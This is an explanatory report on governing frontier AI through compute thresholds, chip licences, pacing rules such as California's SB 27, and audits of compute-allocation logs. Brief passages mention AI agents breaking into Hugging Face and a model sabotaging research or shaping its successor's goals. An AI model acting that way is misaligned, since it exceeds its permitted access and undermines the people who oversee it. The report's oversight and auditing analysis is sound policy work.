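If legislators want to examine the most capable models of the day because nobody yet knows what those models can do, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in these runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in three years to keep pace.

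A legislator might want to control a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. That ability is just as dangerous in a model trained with little compute as in one trained with a lot. If training a model with that ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls tenfold a year, the threshold should be 10^23 FLOP in three years.

By then the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 125,000, or almost 3,000 at the slower rate of one halving every eight months. A law that kept the threshold at 10^26 would cover dozens of models far behind the frontier and miss newer ones that had the dangerous ability but needed much less compute.

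Sacks and Anthropic disagree partly about which of these purposes the law should serve. Sacks's point that leading models are now trained with 10^27 FLOP is a good objection to a threshold meant to identify the frontier. It is a weaker objection to one meant to cover any model with certain abilities, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023.

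A falling threshold eventually becomes impractical. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed to train a given model fell tenfold a year, then in less than four years one H100 could train the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP model by running for a full year. If it halved every eight months, reaching that point would take almost nine years. Barnett concludes that controlling compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. *The Closing Window* therefore proposes restricting some AI research as well, and suggests this would be necessary if governments wanted to restrain progress for more than a few months. If a government is unwilling to restrict research, a falling threshold can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability while the government prepares other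 defences.

### How a limit on chip stocks compares

A rule on holding chips avoids some of these problems. If the regulator counts all the chips a company owns or rents, the company can't avoid the rule by spreading a training run over 23 sites or by moving work from pretraining to later stages.

Limiting a company's stock of compute also slows its search for better methods. Epoch AI points out that many ideas work well in small experiments but fail in large ones, so developers need big clusters to find out which are worth using. The findings on scale also suggest that some improvements bring large gains only in large runs. A company with a capped stock would have to choose between testing ideas, training its next model and serving customers. A limit on the size of single runs would let it do as much of each as it can afford, provided no run exceeds the limit.

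A rule on holding chips does not stop companies below its threshold from eventually developing a capability known to be dangerous. A company just below the Northgate example's threshold of 50,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year for three years, the same chips could train a model in that time that would take 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, far more than any training run so far. Other developers could learn the new methods from publications or departing staff. Distilling an existing model also takes few chips, regardless of any limit on the company that owns the original.

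A holding rule would also cover more companies as hardware gets cheaper. If 50,000 H100-equivalents cost $1.7 billion now, they would cost about $500 million in three years at the faster rate of price improvement. The companies needing a licence would then include many that had fallen far behind the frontier.

### Ways of updating a threshold

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker suggested thresholds that move as models change, combined with other measures of risk. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn make a similar criticism, citing among other examples Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as comparable transformer models after training on less than a sixth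 as many tokens. But they accept that companies need clear criteria, since a vague test with many parts would discourage innovation.

Defenders of thresholds concede much of this, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls for a way to update the threshold. They reply that developers cannot easily cut compute without losing capability. This is true of companies at the frontier, which can combine better methods with more compute and will fall behind if they don't. But if the concern is a fixed level of dangerous capability, a developer only has to match an older model, and better methods let it do that with less compute.

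One remedy is to schedule reviews. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the law's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. A fixed date makes a review more likely, since American agencies review their rules more often when the law sets a clear interval. But if the compute needed to create a given danger falls tenfold a year, even a threshold reset every year will be ten times too high by the time of the next reset.

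Giving a regulator discretion to change the threshold could be faster, as long as the regulator can avoid the ordinary rule-making procedure. That procedure can take 268 days, during which tenfold yearly progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability more than fivefold. Congress could allow interim rules that take effect before the public comments on them. But companies would find it harder to plan, because a data centre takes longer to build than a regulator would need to change the threshold.

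The law could instead define its threshold in "effective compute", for example 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, much as governments adjust payments for inflation. This would require an agreed rate of progress. Epoch AI's range for this rate runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, and thresholds adjusted at those two rates would differ by a factor of more than 15,000 after three years. A simpler option is to add a safety buffer by setting the threshold thirty times lower, because later improvements to a model can help as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. But if training became ten times more efficient each year, this progress would use up the same margin in about eighteen months.

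For a frontier rule, the threshold could be a share of the largest known training run, such as one-tenth. Kumar and Manning's forecast of about 14 to 16 new models a year above that threshold suggests a steady workload for the regulator. However, companies often keep the size of their runs secret, so the regulator would need confidential reports to calculate the threshold. A developer could also escape its duties because a rival had trained a larger model, even though its own model had become no safer.

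Adding up compute across sites is worth doing under any of these schemes, at least for companies under common control. This works less well for a network like Covenant-72B's, whose participants are independent and may each hold only a few chips. Barnett suggests either limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins, which would make monitoring more intrusive.

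A second trigger based on capability works best for a known danger because it applies no matter how little compute the developer used. The AI Act already has one for models below 10^25 FLOP. But by the time a model can be tested, the developer may have copied the weights to many machines, and Barnett notes that nobody can prove to others that every copy of a model is gone. Under a compute licence, the chip threshold could therefore rise with the frontier, and capability tests could limit what licence holders may do with their models. Developers below the chip threshold would still need to report dangerous results under a separate rule.

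## What a compute holder would have to promise

The licensing schemes and bills share many requirements, enough to define a set of safe compute practices. These practices are duties that a compute holder accepts in return for permission to hold chips above a threshold. Each duty must be worded so that an outsider with access to the holder's records, sites or models can tell whether the holder has fulfilled it. Much of what companies say about safety does not meet this condition.

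### Promises about conduct and about outcomes

A holder might promise to start no training run above 10^26 FLOP without telling the regulator. Such a run occupies about 32,000 H100s for ninety days, so it leaves traces in job logs, electricity bills and cloud invoices. If an inspector finds an unreported run of that size, the holder has broken its promise, even if the model never hurt anyone.

The same holder might instead promise that its models are safe. California's SB 53 comes about as close as a law can to making "safe" precise. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Nobody can observe that risk beforehand, even though an investigator can count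 the victims afterwards. A reckless developer may therefore look just like a careful one until something goes wrong, and by then withdrawing its licence achieves little.

A company can keep its promises about conduct, such as reporting every run and guarding its weights well, and still train a dangerous model. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring a favourable independent judgement of the risk before the company goes ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, propose such a rule in *How to pace the US frontier*. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a ceiling, for example less than 1% existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) per month. A company that stayed just under that ceiling for a year would run a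 total risk of about 11%. They think a well-run version would be the ideal regime, but concede that risk assessment is subjective and therefore easier for an incompetent or malicious government to get wrong.

### Seven duties in checkable form

The table restates seven duties from the proposals. In the last row, "capabilities R&D" means research, experiments and training that make AI models more capable.

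| Duty | The holder's claim | Evidence | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Sites and model weights have the required protections | Access logs, vetting records, results of simulated attacks | A missing protection, or a concealed theft |
| Customer checks | It knows who rents large amounts of its compute | Identity and ownership records, billed chip-hours | A large customer whose identity it never verified |
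| Notice of large runs | It starts no run above a set size without telling the regulator | Job logs, chip-hour records | Any unreported run above that size |
| Safety case | It trains only after an assessor accepts its argument | The dated document and the assessor's decision | Starting early, or leaving out contrary evidence |
| Outside evaluation | Evaluators can see the models and records they need | Access logs, the evaluators' own reports | Refusing access, or supplying a weaker model |
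| Ability to stop | It can halt any run within a set time | Timed drills | A failed or skipped drill |
| Use limits | Capabilities R&D takes no more than a set share of its compute | Records of each workload | Exceeding the share, or mislabelling jobs |

The security duty needs a standard, and the usual candidate is the scale in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale ranks a developer's security by which attackers it could probably stop.

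| Level | Attackers | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

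A promise to "reach level 4" is a promise about an outcome, since nobody knows whether the defences would stop a state agency until one attacks. A licence should therefore list the protections that each level requires. RAND's recommendations include keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outsiders to attempt a break-in, all of which an inspector can check. These checks have to be repeated often, because a single visit would provide little assurance about a company that can have thousands of undiscovered security problems. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems while it delayed work on its next model in late 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

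Customer checks apply to holders that rent out their chips. According to a California Senate committee analysis, the state's vetoed SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to identify customers using enough compute to train the largest models. The companies would also have had to ask whether those customers planned to train a model the bill covered. A customer could still divide its work among several accounts, so the provider also has to find out which accounts have the same owner.

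Which training runs a company must report depends on where the regulator sets the threshold. Northgate, the invented developer with 60,000 H100-equivalents, could promise to report runs above 10^26 FLOP and never have to report one, since its ninety-day run falls just short. Earlier training of the same model also has to count toward the threshold, or the company could avoid reporting by dividing one run into several.

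A safety case is harder to judge before training than before release, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to base its case on smaller models built with the same methods, a forecast of what the large one will be able to do, and the safeguards already in place. It can also commit to pausing the run at fixed points for tests, and say which results would end the run. The regulator can check whether the developer paused and how it responded to the results. If the forecast turns out wrong, the developer should have to revise its case, but treating every honest mistake as a breach would encourage vague forecasts.

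SB 1047 would have required third-party audits beginning in 2028. Newer proposals would place evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic accepted outside assessment by METR in October 2026, and the next month METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without such access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in "Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?", objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator under a voluntary agreement can publish a finding but cannot stop a run, so a licence has to specify the consequences of a bad report.

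Being able to stop a model is the easiest duty to test. The December 2026 package of bills in California would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A drill is better evidence than a plan that a developer can carry out a shutdown. Developers save a model's state regularly during training, so they can halt a run and resume it with little lost work. At $1.80 an hour per chip, halting Northgate's 30,000 training chips for an hour would cost $54,000. Stopping a finished model is harder, because copies may be running for customers at many sites.

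### Minimum shares of compute

Limits on use became a central issue in 2026. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not specify how pacing would work. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of pacing. Input limits restrict resources such as compute, safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht would combine all three in sequence.

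The AI Futures Project published its proposals a week after the employees' letter. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies could spend all their compute on inference. A second would allow research to continue if a company used at least, say, 70% of its compute for external inference (running models for outside customers) and 25% for transparent safety work.

Lifland and colleagues chose the word "transparent" because auditors often can't tell safety research from capabilities research. Auditors wouldn't have to under the 25% rule, because the company would publish all code and outputs from the compute it covers, with limited exceptions. Rivals could then copy anything useful and would notice an obvious abuse. This removes much of the incentive to use that compute for capabilities work, though a company with far more chips than its rivals might not mind publishing a method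 that they lacked the chips to use.

If both percentages apply to a company's total compute, only 5% is left for everything else. Northgate now uses 10,000 of its 60,000 H100-equivalents to serve customers. It would have to raise that to 42,000 and give 15,000 to published safety work, which leaves 3,000. Those 3,000 could train a model with 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, a tenth of the compute in Northgate's current run.

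A percentage cap does not limit the absolute amount of research, however. Suppose a rule cut a company's R&D from 50% of its compute, roughly OpenAI's share in 2025, to 30%, and its total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales recently have. Its R&D compute would return to its old level in about seven months. If the rule left only 5%, that would take two and a half years. The company would also have a reason to buy more chips, since each purchase would raise the amount of research it may do. A regulator could prevent this by also limiting the total stock or by adjusting the shares. The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting them based on measured capabilities, using an index such as Epoch AI's and some private tests that companies cannot prepare for.

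Its third option would let companies use a model for AI R&D only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build the next. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

### Amodei's waiting period and five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter commentary, explains what these principles would require of companies at or near the frontier.

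The first principle would require a company to assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and to disclose serious incidents. The second would have government agencies or licensed third parties test models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks, and would let the government block internal training runs as well as releases. The third would place evaluators inside companies to check that safety practices work as described.

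The fourth principle, the waiting period, would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one for 60 to 90 days after finishing it. The fifth would let an agency stop a company from training or deploying a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security. In September Amodei had also suggested limiting the compute used for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, while a compute limit only slows companies down. Parekh observes that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train.

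Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also thinks compliance should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A compute licence could easily provide that protection, because a company might tell a court that the regulator had approved its run.

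Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. During that time it may use the new model for safety and security work, but not for research aimed at making future models more capable. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Parekh reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is only partly checkable. An auditor could see when training ended and which teams used the model afterwards, but Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and whether research is "aimed at" better capabilities depends on its purpose.

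Critics think even the longer wait, 60 days, is too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested both waits in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. The 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but this reason applies whenever companies release new AI models every few months.

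In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, and that Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h.

OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but Parekh notes that they propose no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. By the definition above, their essay is more a statement of intentions than a set of safe compute practices.

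### What SB 27 would require

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would turn two of these ideas into law. State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented it on 7 December 2026. It is still a proposal, and the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

According to Lifland and colleagues, the bill would impose two limits from 1 April 2027 on developers above its thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion a year in frontier R&D spending (compute and staff pay).

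The first is a cap on the percentage of its compute that a developer may use for frontier AI R&D, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a deployment lag, the same idea as Amodei's waiting period. For a set time after a frontier model's weights last changed, the developer could train it further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model internally to automate frontier R&D, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models.

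In August the AI Futures Project advised governments to choose either compute shares or a limit on which models do research. It now thinks the two work well together. The cap on compute would slow research immediately, while the limit on models would matter more once AI did most of the research itself.

Developers would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and their use of compute, along with surveys of employees on how much AI speeds up their work. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

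A companion bill, AB 1, would add embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement to SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses both bills in *RTFB*. He writes that a year earlier, worry about poor or overly aggressive implementation would have kept him from endorsing a bill like SB 27, but he now considers the danger urgent enough to take that risk.

### Gaps in the bill

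The most detailed criticism comes from the bill's supporters. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of its co-sponsors, hope it could slow a developer by as much as a year, but they call that estimate quite optimistic. The bill leaves blank the cap's percentage, the length of the lag and the share of revenue that determines the largest fines. Until legislators fill these in, nobody can say whether the delay would be a year or close to nothing.

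Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are exempt, but Lifland and colleagues would remove or revise this exemption. They worry that a newly trained model below that line could do better research than the older, larger models that the lag allows. That depends on how fast training methods improve. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match one trained nine months earlier with about 5.6 × 10^25, far less than the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models. The exemption would matter much more if progress were faster, or if the developer distilled the small model from a large one. Lifland and colleagues also worry that companies could do enough R&D on small models to get around the cap, or to keep their spending on larger ones below $1 billion and so avoid the bill's main duties.

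Independent checks of the monthly reports would start only on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap took effect. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit the figures, so only the company could check whether it was keeping to the cap.

Each developer could also choose how to measure its compute. Suppose Northgate used 40,000 H100-equivalents to serve customers and 20,000 for research. Measured by peak speed, research would take 33% of its compute. But if the research chips ran at 40% of their peak speed and the chips serving customers at only 10%, research would account for 67% of the operations performed. Northgate would therefore meet a 50% cap on research by the first measure and exceed it by the second. A developer with several kinds of chip could lower its reported research share further by choosing which chips to assign to research.

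Another gap is AI research done by other organizations. A startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any lag, and that compute would not count towards the developer's cap. The developer might then obtain the results through a contract, a purchase or a new employee.

The fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or an unspecified percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is higher. At $1 million a day, a violation lasting a year would cost $365 million. That would hurt a company that had just passed $1 billion in R&D spending, but the largest developers might well pay it to stay ahead, so the percentage matters most for them. Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill, and it has no criminal penalties.

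Timing may be the hardest problem. The limits would begin in April 2027, and one member of the AI Futures Project has a median estimate of May 2027 for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so an April start would require an urgency measure with two-thirds support in both houses.

### The case against limiting use

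Industry's main argument is that delay helps competitors. According to Amodei, as reported by Parekh, the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead, or more if it applied to several models in a row. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This reply is persuasive only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American work, so it weakens as they improve.

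Rules on compute shares would also affect companies unequally. A developer with millions of paying users can meet a high inference requirement without changing much. One that has just bought its first large cluster has no customers to serve, so it would have to leave chips idle, rent them out or give away its service. Mowshowitz expects opponents to call the bills regulatory capture, and replies that the serious restrictions apply only to frontier companies. That answers the charge that the bills would burden small startups, but a share cap could still favour some frontier companies over others.

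Mowshowitz reports that two OpenAI employees welcomed SB 27, while another, who posts as Roon, had mixed feelings because of the fractional caps. Leicht supports pacing but warns that input limits seem easy to game. He also argues that moderate limits could benefit the industry, because if AI advances faster than the government can respond, politicians may shut down a laboratory or ban new models.

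A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* notes that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposals. No member of Congress had formally introduced the bill by early December.

### A model commitment

Northgate could sign the eight clauses below in return for a licence to keep its 60,000 H100-equivalents. The numbers are illustrative. Notice is required at a lower threshold than a safety case because it costs much less. The last clause would burden Northgate most, because it would have to move 26,000 H100-equivalents to other work from training and experiments, which now take about 83% of its compute. Missing a deadline or exceeding a limit would bring a fine, and concealing either would also stop new chip deliveries.

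1. Northgate will report the type, number and location of every AI chip it owns or rents, update the list each month, and obtain permission before its total exceeds 70,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Northgate will keep all copies of its model weights on systems named in the licence, give no more than 50 people access to them, and have an outside team attempt a theft twice a year. It will apply RAND's level 3 protections now and those of level 4 within eighteen months, and report any theft within 24 hours.
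3. Before any customer uses more than 1,000 H100-equivalents at once, Northgate will verify the customer's identity and owners. It will count accounts under common control as one customer.
4. Northgate will give 30 days' notice of any training run that would bring a model's total above 10^25 FLOP, counting all sites and all earlier training of that model.
5. Northgate will not take any model above 5 × 10^25 FLOP until an assessor chosen by the regulator has accepted its safety case. It will pause for tests at the points named there, and continue only if the results meet the stated conditions.
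6. Northgate will give two outside evaluators the same access to models, logs and staff as its own safety team. They may report to the regulator without Northgate's approval.
7. Northgate will halt any training run within fifteen minutes of an order from the regulator, and prove that it can in one unannounced drill each quarter.
8. Northgate will use no more than 40% of its compute for capabilities R&D in any month, measured in H100-equivalent hours by the regulator's conversion table. Any job it cannot classify will count towards the 40%. For 60 days after it finishes training a model above 10^25 FLOP, it will not use that model for capabilities R&D.

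## Checking promises with logs, auditors and inspections

Northgate's model commitment ends with a promise to spend no more than 40% of its compute on capabilities R&D. A regulator can't determine that share from a building or an electricity bill, so it has to start from the company's own records and find ways to test them. Accountants check a company's finances similarly. The method works best on a company that intends to comply, or one that would distort its figures only if it expected not to be caught. Governments dealing with a state that might hide a whole data centre need tools that don't rely on the owner's records.

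The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. According to Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), auditors have to confirm both that a company uses the compute they can see as it claims and that it has no compute they can't see. Lifland argues that nearly every rule that slows AI research needs both checks. Even a waiting period needs both, because a company could run the restricted model on chips that nobody was watching.

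### From log to published figures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure in which a company first records every workload in a database, measured in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Each entry gives the type of chip and the time window, and the other details depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who is responsible | Other details in the entry |
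|---|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account | Model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the results feed into training |
| Inference inside the company | The internal account | The same, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, number of tokens, transcript, the workload it monitors |

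The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. An auditor can use the links to trace an experiment back to the agent that launched it, even if the agent's own entry looks like routine office work. The log has no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their text, so an auditor would have to judge those jobs by who the customer is and how much compute the customer uses.

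The company then converts all its GPU-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Northgate runs its experiments on 8,700 TPUs, which are 18% of its chips but supply a third of its computing power. If it reported raw GPU-hours, its experiments would look about half as large as they are.

Next, the company uses AI and human reviewers to separate capabilities work from everything else. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities R&D even if it also makes models safer. They include generating or filtering data, and any internal inference that supports experiments or training. They admit the definition has many edge cases. For instance, a test that shows where a model fails could help both the safety team and the people planning the next training run. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't gain much capability from work that falls outside the definition.

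The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle. Idle chips include spares, chips under repair, and chips in new racks that aren't running yet. Without this figure, the reported uses would not add up to the company's total stock, and an auditor couldn't tell an unused chip from a missing entry.

Dean and Larsen give an example of the resulting disclosure and a second version in which the company has moved most of its research compute to other uses.

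| Use of compute | Example | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row covers customer conversations that the company later trains on, either directly or after paraphrasing them. Dean and Larsen count this compute towards capabilities, because otherwise a company could produce training data and count the compute as customer service. This brings the capabilities total to 66% in the first version and 20% in the second.

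A company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks. It would also explain its method, give its conversion ratios, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects that aren't capabilities R&D, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used, so that outsiders could judge whether a "safety" project was really safety work.

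Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want false reports to have legal consequences, so they would begin by making the disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Later, the disclosure could move to financial reports, or a regulation with serious penalties could require it directly. They expect a chief executive and board who might be liable for a false figure to order thorough internal checks.

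### Why the basic version is not enough

Dean and Larsen don't think these steps are robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. A company gains little by misreporting a figure that it discloses only for information. Under a cap, each percentage point that Northgate misreports lets it use another 600 H100-equivalents for research.

Their diagram of the process marks seven kinds of attack. Five affect the path from the running job to the database, where an entry could go missing or contain the wrong details. The other two affect the path from the database to the published figures. The company could move research to compute outside its own records, or it could classify capabilities work as something else.

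A manager whose team has reached its limit has a strong incentive to see a borderline project as safety research, or to buy the results from another firm, and can do either without telling an outright lie. Dean and Larsen therefore recommend that each report explicitly state that the company does neither. They also warn that executives might deceive the auditor, or that staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. If staff did so, the board could honestly believe a false report, so its honesty would not protect the auditor.

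Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. The figure is an estimate for a future system, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

Stricter caps need more accurate audits, because the same error is a larger share of what the cap allows. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities R&D from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. If the 6% means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, which is 40% more research compute than the cap allows. The same error would let a company use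 only 15% more than its allowance under a 40% cap, but more than twice its allowance under a 5% cap.

### How many entries to check

An auditor can't read every entry in a large developer's log, but a random sample can reveal a lot. Suppose a share f of the logged work has a false label. One random check misses the false labels with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. So the chance of finding at least one is:

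chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the work has a false label and the auditor checks 300 entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false label is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The table shows how this chance changes with sample size.

| Share with a false label | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
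| 5% | 79% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A sample of 300 entries from a log of a billion is about as informative as the same-sized sample from a log of a hundred thousand, so auditing a very large company need not cost much more than auditing a smaller one.

Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 projects would probably expose a company that had mislabelled 10% of its non-capabilities R&D, but not one that had mislabelled 1%. Over twenty weeks, the fortnightly samples would total 300 projects and have a 95% chance of including at least one false label if the company kept mislabelling 1%. The auditor would still have to work out whether a false label was fraud or an honest mistake. A single error in 300 checks would prove little, but six errors that all reduced the reported research share would be hard to explain as accidents.

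An auditor is more likely to find a large secret training run if it samples log entries in proportion to the compute they used. Suppose Northgate uses 600 chips, 1% of its total, for a secret two-week training run and logs it as a single customer job among a million entries. If each entry is equally likely to be picked, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding the run. If the likelihood is proportional to the compute used, as in Dean and Larsen's sample of projects, the chance of finding the run rises to 95%. The auditor should also draw the sample itself, after the company can no longer change the log.

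The formula depends on two larger assumptions. One is that the log is complete. If Northgate never records a job, no sample of any size can include it, so a company could pass every check with a truthful log of only 90% of its work.

The other assumption is that reviewers recognise every false label they examine. If they recognise only a share d of them, f in the formula becomes f × d. With 1% of the work mislabelled and 300 checks, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78% if reviewers recognise half of the false labels, and to 26% if they recognise one in ten. An auditor could estimate d by mixing in jobs whose true purpose it knows and counting how many the reviewers get right.

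Recognising a false label can take a lot of reading. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators from METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's team had AI do much of the reading and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, reading 300 similar transcripts would cost around $92,000, which is a small sum for a frontier developer. Accuracy is the harder problem, because METR's investigators were still unsure at the end whether their AI had described the other agents' behaviour correctly.

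The publication rule that Lifland and colleagues propose for safety research requires less judgement. They would start with about 5% of compute for this research, low enough to do little harm even if the company used all of it for capabilities, and raise the share to perhaps 25% once the rule seemed to produce real safety results. Researchers could ask the auditors to approve redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company published any advance in capabilities. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a company that has to publish everything may keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments, which would make the research less useful.

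### Evidence from outside the log

An auditor can check whether a log is complete by comparing it with records that the company doesn't control. Chip sellers know how many chips they delivered, and cloud providers know how many they rented out. Northgate's 60,000 H100-equivalents provide 20.16 million chip-hours in two weeks, so the entries in its log, including idle time, should add up to that figure. If they came to only 19 million, the missing 1.16 million chip-hours would equal about 3,450 chips running continuously for the two weeks. Northgate would have to explain the gap, which might have an innocent cause, such as a fault in its logging software.

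This comparison only covers chips that the auditor knows about. Northgate might have others that it bought second-hand, placed with a subsidiary or rented abroad. The regulator would need reports from sellers and cloud companies as well as from Northgate, and might still miss a foreign provider with no duty to report. Research that another company does for Northgate is even harder to find, because the chips belong in that company's log. An auditor could look for it in contracts and payments, or ask where an idea in Northgate's latest model came from.

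Electricity meters can help check reports that chips are idle. At 1,000 watts each, the 30,000 H100s at Northgate's main site draw about 30 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. If Northgate's log showed a fifth of them switched off, the rest should draw no more than about 24 megawatts. A reading close to 30 would contradict the log. A lower reading wouldn't prove the log correct, since chips often run below full load. Total power also doesn't show whether a busy chip is doing research or serving customers.

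Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that before a frontier training run, companies disclose where their large clusters are, who owns them, and each cluster's main energy source and computing power. They would also disclose the run's expected dates and compute, the training data and the model's expected abilities. Belfield would let them limit sensitive details to their home government or another trusted body.

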